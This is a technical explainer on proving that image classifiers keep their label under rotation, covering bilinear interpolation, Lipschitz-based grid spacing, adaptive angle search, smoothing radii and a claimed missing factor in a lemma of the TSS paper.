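# Certifying image classifiers against rotation with a finite grid of angles and Lipschitz bounds

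## What does a rotation certificate promise, and why is testing many angles not enough?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, functions whose many adjustable numbers are set by training on labelled examples. A network that correctly labels a level photograph of a truck may mislabel the same truck when the camera tilts by ten degrees. Robustness certification is the branch of machine learning that tries to rule out such errors by proof. A rotation certificate is a proof that, for one given image, a classifier returns the same label at every angle in a stated range, such as −30° to 30°.

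The range contains infinitely many angles, but a computer can run the classifier on only finitely many rotated images. How serious this problem is depends on how rotation changes the pixels.

### How a computer rotates an image

A greyscale image is a table of numbers, one per pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour image has three such tables. The classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for each label, and its answer is the label with the highest score. The margin is that label's score minus the highest score of any other label. As long as the margin stays above zero, the answer stays the same.

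Pixels sit at whole-number positions, and a turned pixel almost never lands on one. If a program pushed every pixel forward to its new place, some places would receive two pixels and others none. Image software therefore works backwards. For each pixel (i, j) of the new image it finds the point (u, v) of the original that the rotation carries there. With (c₁, c₂) for the centre of the image and θ for the angle, this inverse rotation is

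u = c₁ + (i − c₁) cos θ + (j − c₂) sin θ

v = c₂ − (i − c₁) sin θ + (j − c₂) cos θ

The point (u, v) usually falls between pixels. Bilinear interpolation gives it a value by averaging the four pixels around it, with more weight on the nearer ones. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, write the rule as a sum over all pixel values p(k, l) of the original:

I(u, v) = Σₖ Σₗ p(k, l) · max(0, 1 − |u − k|) · max(0, 1 − |v − l|)

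Each factor falls to zero at a distance of one pixel, so at most four terms of the sum survive.

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) works through one pixel of a handwritten digit rotated by 45°. Pixel coordinates are odd integers, so neighbours are two units apart. The pixel at (5, 1) in the rotated image takes its value from the point (2.83, 4.24) in the original, which lies between the pixels at (1, 3), (3, 3), (1, 5) and (3, 5). The nearest, (3, 5), gets a weight of about 0.57, (3, 3) gets 0.35, and the other two share the remaining 0.08. The weighted average is about 0.30, a dark grey.

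When a square image rotates about its centre, some pixels near the corners of the new image trace back to points outside the original frame, where there are no pixel values to average. The software has to fill in these missing values, which is called padding. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, mirror the image at its edges to avoid black wedges. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, set everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image to black. On a square image this circle covers π/4 of the area, so the classifier loses about a fifth of the picture. However, the mask prevents pixels from changing colour abruptly when their source points cross the edge of the frame. Such jumps would invalidate a proof about the angles between those tested.

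### The property to be proved

Write x for the image, R(x, θ) for the image turned by θ, and h for the label that the classifier returns. A certificate for the range [a, b] proves that

h(R(x, θ)) = h(x) for every θ with a ≤ θ ≤ b.

Each rotation certificate applies to only one image, one classifier and one rotation method, including its interpolation and padding. It doesn't prove that the label is correct. A classifier that labels a cat "dog" at every angle satisfies the equation, and so does one that labels every image "dog".

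Researchers therefore count a certificate only if the classifier also labels the image correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that meet both conditions. Clean accuracy is the share of unrotated test images that the classifier labels correctly. Empirical accuracy lies between the two and is the share that it still labels correctly after an attack, which searches for a bad angle. Suppose that a classifier labels 440 of 500 test images correctly, that an attack finds a bad angle for 90 of those, and that a prover certifies 310 of the rest. Clean accuracy is then 88%, empirical accuracy 70% and certified accuracy 62%. The remaining 40 images are undecided, because either the attack missed a bad angle or there is none and the prover was too weak to show it.

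Certified accuracy therefore cannot exceed empirical accuracy if the prover is sound, meaning that it never certifies a false claim. A sound prover may still fail to certify many true claims.

When a search finds no failure in an undecided image, how much that suggests the image is safe depends on how good the search was. Theau and Ducoffe tested a system for landing aircraft that locates the corners of a runway in a camera image and computes the aircraft's position from them. They counted an error of more than 1,000 metres as a failure. The standard attack follows the gradient, repeatedly adjusting the angle in whichever direction increases the error. It often did worse than trying random angles, so an engineer who relied on it alone would have thought the system safer than it was. Theau and Ducoffe attribute this to an error curve with many local peaks where the search gets stuck. Their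 system estimates a position rather than choosing a label, but they present the result as an extension of earlier findings on classifiers.

### How much damage rotation does

The 2021 conference version of *TSS* reports measurements on networks with no defence against rotation. Li and colleagues drew 500 test images from each of three standard datasets: MNIST (small handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

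| Images | Range of angles | Clean accuracy | Empirical accuracy, random attack | Empirical accuracy, stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±50° | 98.6% | 12.2% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 88.6% | 65.6% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ±30° | 88.6% | 21.6% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ±30° | 74.4% | 40.0% | 37.0% |

Under attack, the network's accuracy on MNIST falls to barely above the roughly 10% expected from random guessing. The random attack does almost as well as the stronger ones, presumably because the angle is the only variable to search over. Finding angles that fool the network is easy here, but showing that none are left is harder.

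Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, partly blame training data for the mistakes that CLIP, a widely used model trained on captioned images, makes on unusual views. They observe that photographs on the internet mostly show things upright.

More recent measurements suggest that the weakness persists, though unevenly. In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested two common pretrained networks on a benchmark of rotated ImageNet objects. ResNet50 labelled 48.0% correctly and ViT-B16 38.8%. The benchmark also pastes the objects onto new backgrounds, so the errors cannot all be attributed to rotation. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that the accuracy of small convolutional networks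 falls steadily as the angle grows from 0° to 20°, where the most robust variants are just above 62%.

Large vision-language models, which take both images and text, do much better on some material. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, asked such models whether one image was a rotated copy of another. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of the true pairs when they were photographs turned by multiples of 90°, but only 70% when they were handwritten characters turned by 10° to 90°. Recognising a match is a different task from naming an object, and a model can fail at the first even if its labels don't change under rotation. Qiu and colleagues also compared the internal features that several image encoders compute for a character before and after rotation. The features stayed similar up to about 30° and became less similar beyond that. So it would be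 an overstatement to say that every modern model fails at a slight tilt. But all these newer figures are averages over chosen angles, whereas the table above gives accuracy at the worst angle in a range, which is the quantity a certificate bounds.

### Why certificates against pixel noise do not help

Most work on certification concerns small changes to the brightness of individual pixels rather than rotation. It usually measures these changes by the l2 distance between two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. A pixel-noise certificate proves that the label stays the same for every image within some l2 distance of the original. It would also cover the rotated images if they all lay within that distance.

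Rotated images generally lie far outside the l2 ball that a norm-based certificate covers. A point 100 pixels from the centre of an image moves about 1.7 pixels for each degree of rotation, enough to shift an edge onto different pixels. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing a single pixel from black to white gives an l2 distance of 1. Suppose a handwritten digit has 100 white pixels on a black background, and a rotation moves half of the stroke onto pixels that were black. Fifty pixels turn black and fifty turn white, so the l2 distance is √100 = 10.

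A stronger pixel-noise certificate would not solve this problem. The distance from this digit to an entirely black image is also 10, so a certificate wide enough to include the rotated digit would have to include the black image too, and no sensible classifier gives the digit and a black image the same label. Li and colleagues list these large distances as the first of two obstacles to certifying such transformations. The second is interpolation error.

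Certifying against rotation is tractable because rotation produces only a small fraction of the images at that distance. The rotated versions of x form a single curve, parameterized by the angle, in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and a rotation certificate has to cover only that curve.

### Where enumeration works and where it stops

When a transformation can produce only finitely many versions of an image, testing them all can prove robustness. For example, if an image may shift by up to four whole pixels in each direction, there are 9 × 9 = 81 versions of it. If the classifier gives all 81 the same label, then no allowed shift changes the label of that image. This proof requires no theory of the network or access to its internals.

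*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) ​presents VeriVis, a tool built on this idea, and tests it on fifteen vision systems, including commercial services accessible only over the internet. Across twelve kinds of transformation, VeriVis completed a proof for an average of 31.7% of the test images. It also found up to 64.8 times as many violations as gradient-based methods did, which is another reason to treat surviving a gradient attack as weak evidence that a classifier is robust.

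VeriVis can also check a continuous range of rotations with a finite number of tests, because it rotates images without interpolating. It moves each pixel along its arc and rounds the position to the nearest whole pixel, so the result changes only when some pixel crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. Between crossings the image stays the same, and one test covers all the angles in that stretch. For an image of 299 × 299 pixels and a range of ±2°, Pei and colleagues calculate that at most 95,496 angles need testing. At the same density, a range of ±30° would require about 1.4 million.

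Bilinear interpolation removes the ranges of angles over which the image stays the same. In the worked example from Balunović et al., a pixel has the value 0.98 at an angle of 0.1 radians (about 6°), 0.92 at 0.4 radians and 0.44 at 0.7 radians (about 40°), and it passes through every value in between. Each new angle can therefore give a new image. Balunović et al. note that brute force can check the finitely many images of a discrete setting, but that their setting has uncountably many. Rounding the interpolated values to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file would make the number of images finite again. But a pixel could then change at every brightness step along its path, and the number of angles to test would grow well beyond what VeriVis already needs.

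The remaining option is to test a sample of angles, but the results don't by themselves show how the classifier behaves at the angles skipped. An experiment with image shifts in *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) illustrates the problem. It counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly at every shift on a grid. Networks designed to withstand whole-pixel shifts kept their accuracy on a grid of 169 such shifts, but their accuracy fell slightly when the grid used half-pixel steps. Testing more whole-pixel shifts could not have revealed this loss.

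The same thing can happen with angles, and a finer grid does not remove the problem. Suppose the margin is exactly 2 at every whole degree. It could be 2 everywhere, or it could be 2 − 5 sin²(πθ), with θ in degrees, which equals 2 at each whole degree but drops to −3 halfway between, where the label has changed. Testing every tenth of a degree would reveal these drops but miss those in a curve that oscillates ten times as fast.

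The harmless curve differs from the others in how steep it is. A Lipschitz constant is a number L such that a function changes by at most L times the change in its input. For example, if L is 2 per degree and the margin is 2 at 10°, then the margin is at least 1 at 10.5°. The wiggling curve changes by almost 16 per degree at its steepest. A proof that the margin never changes by more than 2 per degree would exclude the wiggling curve, along with every other curve that equals 2 at the whole degrees and reaches zero somewhere between them.

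## How can finitely many angles prove something about all of them?

Suppose we can prove that the margin changes by at most L per degree. Then the margins at a grid of angles bound the margin at every angle in between, and simple arithmetic shows whether it could reach zero.

Let y be the label that the classifier gives the unrotated image, and let m(θ) be the margin of y at angle θ, which is negative when another label scores higher than y. A certificate has to show that m(θ) is positive for every angle in the range.

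### The bound between two neighbouring angles

Take two neighbouring grid angles c and d, with c < d, and any angle θ between them. On the way from c to θ the margin can fall by at most L(θ − c), and on the way from d to θ by at most L(d − θ). This gives two inequalities:

m(θ) ≥ m(c) − L(θ − c)

m(θ) ≥ m(d) − L(d − θ)

Adding them makes θ disappear from the right-hand side, and dividing by two gives

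m(θ) ≥ (m(c) + m(d))/2 − L(d − c)/2.

The first term is the average of two measured margins. The second term, the slack, comes from the Lipschitz constant. For example, suppose L is 0.4 per degree and the margin is 0.12 at 10° and 0.20 at 10.5°. The average is 0.16 and the slack is 0.10, so the margin is at least 0.06 everywhere between the two angles.

Without further information about the margin, this bound cannot be improved. Draw a line that starts at m(c) and falls to the right with slope L, and another that starts at m(d) and falls to the left with slope L. Together they form a V:

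v(θ) = max{ m(c) − L(θ − c), m(d) − L(d − θ) }

This function never changes faster than L per degree, and it agrees with both measurements, so the true margin could be v. Its lowest point is where the lines cross, at

θ* = (c + d)/2 + (m(c) − m(d))/(2L),

and its value there is exactly the bound. In the example the lines cross at 10.15°, where both have the value 0.06. Measurements further away don't help, because the lines that start from them lie on or below the V between c and d.

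Some methods, including that of Cohen and colleagues, measure at the middle of each interval instead of at its ends. Every angle in the interval is then within (d − c)/2 of a measurement, so the slack is again L(d − c)/2.

### How fine the grid must be

Let h be the grid spacing and μ the smallest margin at any grid angle. The bound is then at least μ − Lh/2 in every interval, which is positive whenever

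h < 2μ/L.

For example, if the range is −30° to 30°, L is 0.4 per degree, and the smallest measured margin is 0.12, the spacing must be below 0.6°. A spacing of 0.5° leaves a guaranteed margin of 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02. It divides the 60 degrees into 120 intervals, so the classifier has to run at 121 angles.

If the smallest margin were 0.06, the spacing limit would drop to 0.3°. At a spacing of 0.5°, the bound would be 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04, which leaves open whether the label changes between grid angles. At 0.25°, the bound would be 0.01, which is enough to certify the classifier using 241 angles. Halving the margin or doubling L roughly doubles the number of angles needed.

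The smallest margin is unknown until the classifier has run, so in practice one picks a spacing, measures the margins, and refines the grid if the bound fails. If the scores can be computed exactly and L is correct, this process ends in an answer unless the true minimum margin is exactly zero, in which case it may continue forever. If the minimum is positive, every grid with a spacing below 2/L times that minimum passes. If the margin is negative somewhere, it is negative over an interval of angles, and a fine enough grid includes an angle in that interval.

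### Putting the angles where the margin is small

A uniform grid checks more angles than necessary wherever the margin is large or changes slowly. One remedy is to compute a separate Lipschitz constant for each interval, which is valid because the proof above uses L only between c and d. Suppose the limit of 0.4 per degree is needed only from −30° to −20°, and 0.1 is enough elsewhere. With a smallest margin of 0.12, a spacing of 0.5° covers the steep part in 20 intervals and a spacing of 2° covers the rest in 25. This reduces the number of angles from 121 to 46.

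The other remedy is to split only the intervals that fail. Piyavskii and Shubert published the classic algorithm in 1972. *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2020) describes it as a search for a maximum, but here it searches for the smallest margin. The V shapes between neighbouring measurements form a sawtooth curve below the true margin. The algorithm finds the lowest point of the sawtooth, measures the margin there and replaces the V with two shallower ones. It can stop with a certificate once the whole sawtooth is above zero, or with a counterexample once a measured margin is negative.

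Deterministic optimistic optimisation (DOO) is a simpler related method. It divides the range at points fixed in advance, usually by halving, and bounds each piece from a measurement at its centre. At each step it splits the piece with the worst bound. The procedure in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) also splits intervals but uses the two-endpoint bound, so neighbouring intervals share a measurement.

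How much this saves depends on the shape of the margin curve. Take m(θ) = 0.12 + 0.1|θ| over the same 60 degrees, again with L = 0.4. The margin is 0.12 at 0° and rises to 3.12 at either end. Each method stops when all its bounds are positive:

| How the angles are chosen | Angles needed |
|---|---|
| Coarsest uniform grid that passes | 77 |
| DOO with halving, measured at centres | 39 |
| Halving, measured at endpoints | 21 |
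| Piyavskii–Shubert | 17 |

Halving saves no angles if the margin is 0.12 at every angle. It then continues until all the intervals are about 0.47° wide, which takes 129 angles, whereas a uniform grid with a spacing just under 0.6° needs 102. A flat curve at this height needs so many angles because a V that touches zero fits in any gap of 0.6° or more.

Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021) proved a general version of this observation in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*. For a function f of one variable, the fewest evaluations needed to find the maximum and prove that the answer is within ε of it is the integral of 1/(max f − f + ε), up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. Even an algorithm that knows f in advance needs about that many, because its proof must hold for every function that fits the measurements.

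For a certificate, f is the negative of the margin, and it is enough to know the minimum margin to within its own size. The integral then becomes ∫ dθ/m(θ). The spacing rule gives the same integral. Near an angle θ, a gap can be about 2m(θ)/L wide, so the number of gaps is about (L/2) ∫ dθ/m(θ). For the curve in the table, this is about 13, while Piyavskii–Shubert uses 16.

Each step of splitting depends on the result of the one before, whereas a graphics processor can evaluate a whole uniform grid at once. Cohen and colleagues therefore replaced DOO with a uniform grid in their tool, Super-DeepG, but kept the separate constants for each interval.

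### Bounding the class scores

Everything so far takes L as given. Rotation turns the angle into pixel values, and the network turns those pixel values into the scores that determine the margin. The most direct way to get L is to bound how fast the output of each step can change with its input, then multiply the two bounds.

Let S be the largest l2 distance that the rotated image can move per degree, which follows from the rotation formula and the pixel values. Let K be a Lipschitz constant of the network, so that the list of scores moves by at most K times the l2 distance between two images. The margin is a difference between two scores, and one can rise while the other falls, which adds a factor of √2. The margin therefore changes by at most

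L = √2 · K · S

per degree. DeepGO and GeoRobust, two earlier tools that Durand and colleagues mention, likewise apply Lipschitz optimisation to the network itself.

The difficulty is finding a useful K. Computing the smallest valid K is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every network. The usual substitute is to multiply the constants of the layers. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the most it can stretch any difference between two inputs is the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value. Common activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, don't stretch differences at all. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, give the resulting bound for a network with l + 1 linear layers:

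K ≤ σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(Wₗ₊₁),

where σ is the spectral norm.

This product is a valid bound, but it is often far too large because it covers the worst case, in which the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction that the next layer stretches most. If one layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and another by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, together they leave every input unchanged. The true constant is then 1, but the product of the norms is 100. The error compounds with depth. Twenty layers with a spectral norm of 2 each give a product of about a million. With S = 1 per degree and a margin of 5, the spacing would have to be below seven millionths of a degree, and a range of 60 degrees would take about nine million rotated images.

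The product bound can be improved because, as Syed and Hu point out, it ignores the fact that the slope of ReLU and similar functions always lies between 0 and 1. LipSDP, a method based on semidefinite programming (a form of optimisation over matrices), uses this fact to get much smaller constants, but it takes too much computation for large networks. Syed and Hu derive formulas that need less computation than LipSDP and give constants between those of LipSDP and the product bound.

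*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) instead computes constants that hold only within a small region of inputs. As the region shrinks, the bound approaches the network's actual rate of change at the centre. This would suit a rotation certificate, because an image moves only a short distance between neighbouring angles. However, the method covers plain feedforward networks, and most image classifiers have a more complicated structure.

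Another option is to build the network so that K is 1 from the start. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) review ten years of work on such 1-Lipschitz networks in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Many of these networks use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. One way to get an orthogonal matrix is to compute exp(A − Aᵀ) from a square matrix A, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The result is orthogonal for every A, so training can adjust A freely while the layer's constant stays at 1. The product over all layers is then also 1, which makes the layer-by-layer bound meaningful, according to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025). With K = 1, S = 1 per degree and a margin of 0.5, the spacing only has to be below 0.71°, so 86 angles cover the 60 degrees.

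The required spacing depends on the ratio of the margin to K, so a constant of 1 is not enough by itself. Dividing all the scores of an ordinary network by its K gives a constant of 1, but it shrinks the margins by the same factor and leaves the required spacing unchanged. Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to margins gives certificates that are correct but close to zero. Training therefore uses a loss that penalises small margins even when the label is right.

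Lipschitz networks have long been smaller and less accurate than ordinary ones. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. That result is for pixel noise within an l2 distance of 1 and does not directly cover rotation.

Transformers are harder to bound because their attention layers multiply the input by weights that depend on the input, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. Researchers have designed substitutes for attention that do have such a constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. Bounding the scores directly is therefore not yet practical for existing transformer classifiers.

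### Bounding how far the image moves

The constant K is unnecessary if another method can certify each grid image against pixel noise within an l2 ball of radius r around it. A single ball is too small to contain all the rotated images, but each ball only has to reach halfway to the next grid image.

No angle is more than h/2 from the grid, so no rotated image is further than Sh/2 from the nearest grid image. If every ball has a radius of at least r and carries the label y, the certificate holds whenever

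h < 2r/S.

This is the earlier spacing rule with r in place of the margin and S in place of L. For a network with a known constant K, the two approaches give the same condition, because a margin of m certifies a radius of m/(√2K), and putting that radius into the rule gives h < 2m/(√2KS).

The advantage is that the balls can come from a separate method. Li and colleagues obtain them from a smoothed classifier, which returns the label that its base model gives most often when random noise is added to the image. The certified radius depends on how often the winning label appears, so the base model can be any network, including a transformer. The Lipschitz argument then applies only to the rotated image, which has an explicit formula.

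Li and colleagues also use a two-endpoint bound, in their case an upper bound on the squared l2 distance between rotated images. Their printed formula adds L times the spacing, which is sound, but half that would be enough.

### Bounding each pixel

The Lipschitz argument can also apply to individual pixels alone. A pixel's value is a known function of the rotation angle. A program computes it at several angles in an interval and fits one straight line below the results and another above. It then uses a Lipschitz constant to bound how far the pixel's value could cross either line between those angles. Moving the lines outward by that amount gives linear pixel bounds, which enclose the pixel's value at every angle in the interval.

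Together, the bounds for all pixels define a region that contains the image rotated by any angle in the interval. A network verifier, a program that proves statements about all inputs in a region, then tries to prove that the classifier assigns the label y to every image in this region. Cohen and colleagues use this method, and Durand and colleagues extend it from rotations in the image plane to changes in camera position and direction.

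This method uses the grid only to bound the pixel values, so the proof doesn't depend on the network's scores at the grid angles. It also doesn't need a Lipschitz constant for the network or a smoothed classifier. But the region includes images that are not rotations of x, because each pixel can take any value between its two lines independently of the other pixels. The verifier has to prove the label for those images too, so it may fail even when every true rotation gets that label. Splitting the range into shorter sub-intervals brings the lines closer together and removes many of these extra images, but the verifier then has to run once for each sub-interval.

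## How fast does an image change as it turns?

Certificates based on l2 balls need a bound on how fast the rotated image changes with the angle. *Provable Robust Learning Based on Transformation-Specific Smoothing* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2020), since retitled *TSS*, derives this bound starting from a single pixel.

### The speed of a source point

To fill pixel (i, j) of the rotated image, the software reads the original image at the source point (u, v). As the angle θ grows, this point travels along a circle around the centre (c₁, c₂). Differentiating the inverse rotation gives its velocity:

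du/dθ = −(i − c₁) sin θ + (j − c₂) cos θ = v − c₂

dv/dθ = −(i − c₁) cos θ − (j − c₂) sin θ = −(u − c₁)

The length of this velocity vector is √((u − c₁)² + (v − c₂)²), the distance from the source point to the centre. Rotation preserves that distance, so it equals the pixel's own distance d from the centre. The source point therefore moves at d pixels per radian. For a pixel 14 pixels from the centre, this is 14 pixels per radian, or about 0.24 pixels per degree.

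### The change in value inside one cell

Four neighbouring pixels form the corners of a square cell. Let a and b, both between 0 and 1, give the position of the source point inside its cell, and let p₀₀, p₁₀, p₀₁ and p₁₁ be the values at the corners. Bilinear interpolation then gives the value

I = (1 − a)(1 − b) p₀₀ + a(1 − b) p₁₀ + (1 − a)b p₀₁ + ab p₁₁.

If only a changes, the slope is

(1 − b)(p₁₀ − p₀₀) + b(p₁₁ − p₀₁).

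This slope is a weighted average of two differences between neighbouring pixels. Let Δ be the cell's colour range, its brightest corner minus its darkest. Neither difference can be larger than Δ, so neither can the slope. The same bound holds if only b changes. When both change, the value changes at a rate of at most Δ(|da/dθ| + |db/dθ|).

The two rates in the bracket are the sides of a right triangle whose hypotenuse is the speed of the source point. The two shorter sides of a right triangle add up to at most √2 times the hypotenuse, so

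|dI/dθ| ≤ √2 · Δ · d.

Lemma 9 of the paper states this bound for any smooth path through the image, with the speed along the path in place of d.

No factor smaller than √2 works for every cell. In a cell with the value 0 at one corner and 1 at the two adjacent corners, the value rises by 1 per pixel along either side from the 0 corner. A source point that leaves this corner diagonally moves 1/√2 of a pixel along each side per pixel travelled, so the value rises at a rate of 1/√2 + 1/√2 = √2 per pixel. It rises this fast only at the corner itself. If the fourth corner also has the value 1, the rate has halved by the middle of the cell.

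Suppose the colour range is 0.2 for the pixel at d = 14. The pixel's value then changes by at most √2 · 0.2 · 14 ≈ 3.96 per radian, or about 0.069 per degree.

### Radians and degrees

The derivative of sin θ is cos θ only if θ is in radians, so the formulas above give constants per radian. Li and colleagues define the rotation in degrees but differentiate as if the angle were in radians, so anyone who programs their formulas has to convert the units.

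Mixing up degrees and radians can make a certificate useless or false. Over half a degree, the example pixel can change by at most 0.035. Multiplying the constant per radian by 0.5, the angle in degrees, gives 1.98, almost twice the difference between black and white. This bound is sound, but hardly any image would be certified with it. Multiplying the constant per degree by half a degree expressed in radians gives 0.0006, which is 57 times too small. A program with that error could certify images that the classifier gets wrong at some angle in the range.

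### Crossing from one cell to the next

The bound on the slope holds inside a single cell, but a source point may cross several cells as the image turns. Crossing a border doesn't invalidate the bound, because the interpolated value doesn't jump there. Along their shared side, both cells interpolate between the same two pixels and give the same result.

The slope can still change abruptly between cells, but the value does not jump. If a source point moves along a row of pixels with the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, its value rises by 0.2 per pixel up to the middle pixel and by 0.5 per pixel after it, and it is 0.4 at the middle pixel from either side. Because the value is continuous, the total change over a path is at most the sum of the changes within its cells, so the largest slope limit of any cell on the path is a valid Lipschitz constant for the whole path. From here on, Δ is the largest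 colour range of any single cell that the source point passes over.

### The edge of the frame

A rotated pixel's value can jump when its source point crosses the edge of the original image. If the software pads with black and the source point leaves the image next to a pixel of value 0.8, the rotated pixel's value drops from 0.8 to 0 at a single angle. A function with such a jump has no Lipschitz constant, because its value changes by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily small difference in angle.

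The black mask in *TSS* removes these jumps. For an image of W × H pixels, Li and colleagues keep only the pixels whose distance from the centre is less than (min{W, H} − 1)/2 and set all others to 0 after the rotation. As the angle changes, the source point of each remaining pixel moves along a circle inside the frame, so it never crosses an edge. The other pixels stay black at every angle.

Mirroring the image at its edges, as Theau and Ducoffe do, would also keep the values continuous, but a certificate would then cover only rotated images whose corners contain mirrored content. The mask overwrites the corners, so the certificate does not depend on the padding. Li and colleagues point out that a real camera fills the corners with other parts of the scene, which the mask also removes. The classifier then has to apply the mask to every image it receives.

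Keeping only the pixels inside the circle shrinks the view. In a 32 × 32 image, the size used in CIFAR-10, 740 of the 1,024 pixels remain, a loss of 28%. This is more than the 21% of a square's area that lies outside its inscribed circle, because the radius used here is 15.5 pixels rather than 16. At 224 × 224 pixels, the size to which Li and colleagues crop ImageNet photographs, the loss is about 22%. A 1920 × 1080 image would lose 56%. How much this hurts accuracy depends on what the lost pixels show. A handwritten digit on a black background loses almost nothing, whereas a photograph may lose part of the object or useful surroundings.

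The same technique doesn't remove every jump when an image shrinks instead of turning, because the black border moves inwards. Li and colleagues count at most W + H scale factors where a jump can occur, and they treat the ranges on either side of each jump separately.

### From one pixel to the whole image

Combining the limits for all pixels gives a bound on S, the speed of the whole image in l2 distance:

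S ≤ √( Σ (√2 · d · Δ)² ),

where the sum runs over all unmasked pixels and, in a colour image, over the three colour channels.

In a greyscale checkerboard of 32 × 32 pixels that alternates between 0.5 and 0.7, every cell has a colour range of 0.2. Summing over the 740 pixels inside the circle gives a bound of about 83.5 per radian, or 1.46 per degree. Rotating the image 0.05° away from a grid angle therefore changes it by an l2 distance of at most 0.073.

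Li and colleagues use a different quantity, which lets them combine a Lipschitz constant with measured distances. Let α₁, α₂, … be the grid angles. For each one they define the squared l2 distance from the rotated image to that grid image:

gᵢ(θ) = ‖R(x, θ) − R(x, αᵢ)‖²

Here R(x, θ) includes the mask. Between αᵢ and αᵢ₊₁, the smaller of gᵢ(θ) and gᵢ₊₁(θ) is the squared distance from R(x, θ) to the nearer of the two grid images. The square root of its largest value over the whole range of angles bounds the interpolation error, which has to stay below the certified radius of the smoothed classifier.

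Squaring the distance makes it a plain sum over pixels, so the Lipschitz constants of the pixels can simply be added. Write I(θ) for the value of one pixel. It contributes (I(θ) − I(αᵢ))² to gᵢ, and for two angles θ and θ′ the change in this contribution factorises:

(I(θ) − I(αᵢ))² − (I(θ′) − I(αᵢ))² = (I(θ) − I(θ′)) · (I(θ) + I(θ′) − 2I(αᵢ))

By Lemma 9, the factor I(θ) − I(θ′) is at most √2 · d · Δ · |θ − θ′| in size. The other factor is at most twice the largest difference between the pixel's value and its value at the grid angle. Pixel values are never negative, so this difference can't exceed the brightest corner among all the cells that the source point passes over. Let B be the value of that corner. Each pixel then has the constant 2√2 · d · Δ · B, and a constant for all the functions gᵢ is

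L = maxᵢ Σ 2√2 · d · Δ · B.

Each factor has a simple origin:

| Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 2 | squaring the difference |
| √2 | diagonal movement through a cell |
| d | the speed of the source point |
| Δ | the largest colour range of any one cell on the path |
| B | the brightest corner of any cell on the path |

To find Δ and B, a program traces the arc of each source point from one grid angle to the next. At any point on the arc, rounding u and v down to whole numbers gives one corner of the cell containing that point, and adding 1 to either coordinate or both gives the other three. On a fine grid, the arc is short and usually touches only one or a few cells. For each pair of neighbouring grid angles, the program adds up the constants of all unmasked pixels in all colour channels, then keeps the largest total over all pairs.

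If its brightest corner has a value of 0.7, the example pixel at d = 14 contributes 2√2 · 14 · 0.2 · 0.7 ≈ 5.54 per radian, or 0.097 per degree. This contribution is in units of squared distance, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.069 per degree by which the pixel's value can change.

### A missing factor in Lemma 4

Lemma 4 of the paper gives this constant as

L = maxᵢ Σ 2 · d · Δ · B,

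which is too small by a factor of √2. The proof contains two slips that partly cancel. Li and colleagues calculate the speed of the source point as √2 · d, although sin² and cos² add up to 1, which makes it d. This gives a limit of 2 · d · Δ on the slope of a pixel, larger than necessary but valid. They then multiply it by B alone, leaving out the factor of 2 that comes from squaring the difference. The complete product would have been 4 · d · Δ · B with their speed, or 2√2 · d · Δ · B with the correct one.

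Their constant for scaling is also missing the factor of 2. They calculate the speed correctly there, so the constant is half of what the proof supports. Li's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*, includes the same work and repeats the rotation lemma and both slips.

The printed lemma is false in general. One counterexample is a 4 × 4 checkerboard of black and white pixels, with 0° and 90° as the only grid angles. Only the four middle pixels are unmasked. Each lies 1/√2 from the centre, and both Δ and B are 1, so the printed constant is 4 · 2/√2 ≈ 5.66 per radian. At 90°, each of the four pixels has switched from black to white or from white to black. Just before that angle, each value is changing at a rate of 1 per radian, and its squared difference from the starting value is growing at 2 per radian. Over the four pixels, g₁ therefore grows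 at 8 per radian, which exceeds the printed constant and equals the constant with 2√2 in place of 2.

The error is harmless when the grid is fine. A pixel's contribution can change faster than the printed constant allows only if the pixel's value differs from its value at the grid angle by more than B/√2. That difference is at most √2 · Δ times the distance the source point has moved since the grid angle, and Δ is at most B. The printed constant is therefore correct as long as no source point moves more than half a pixel between neighbouring grid angles.

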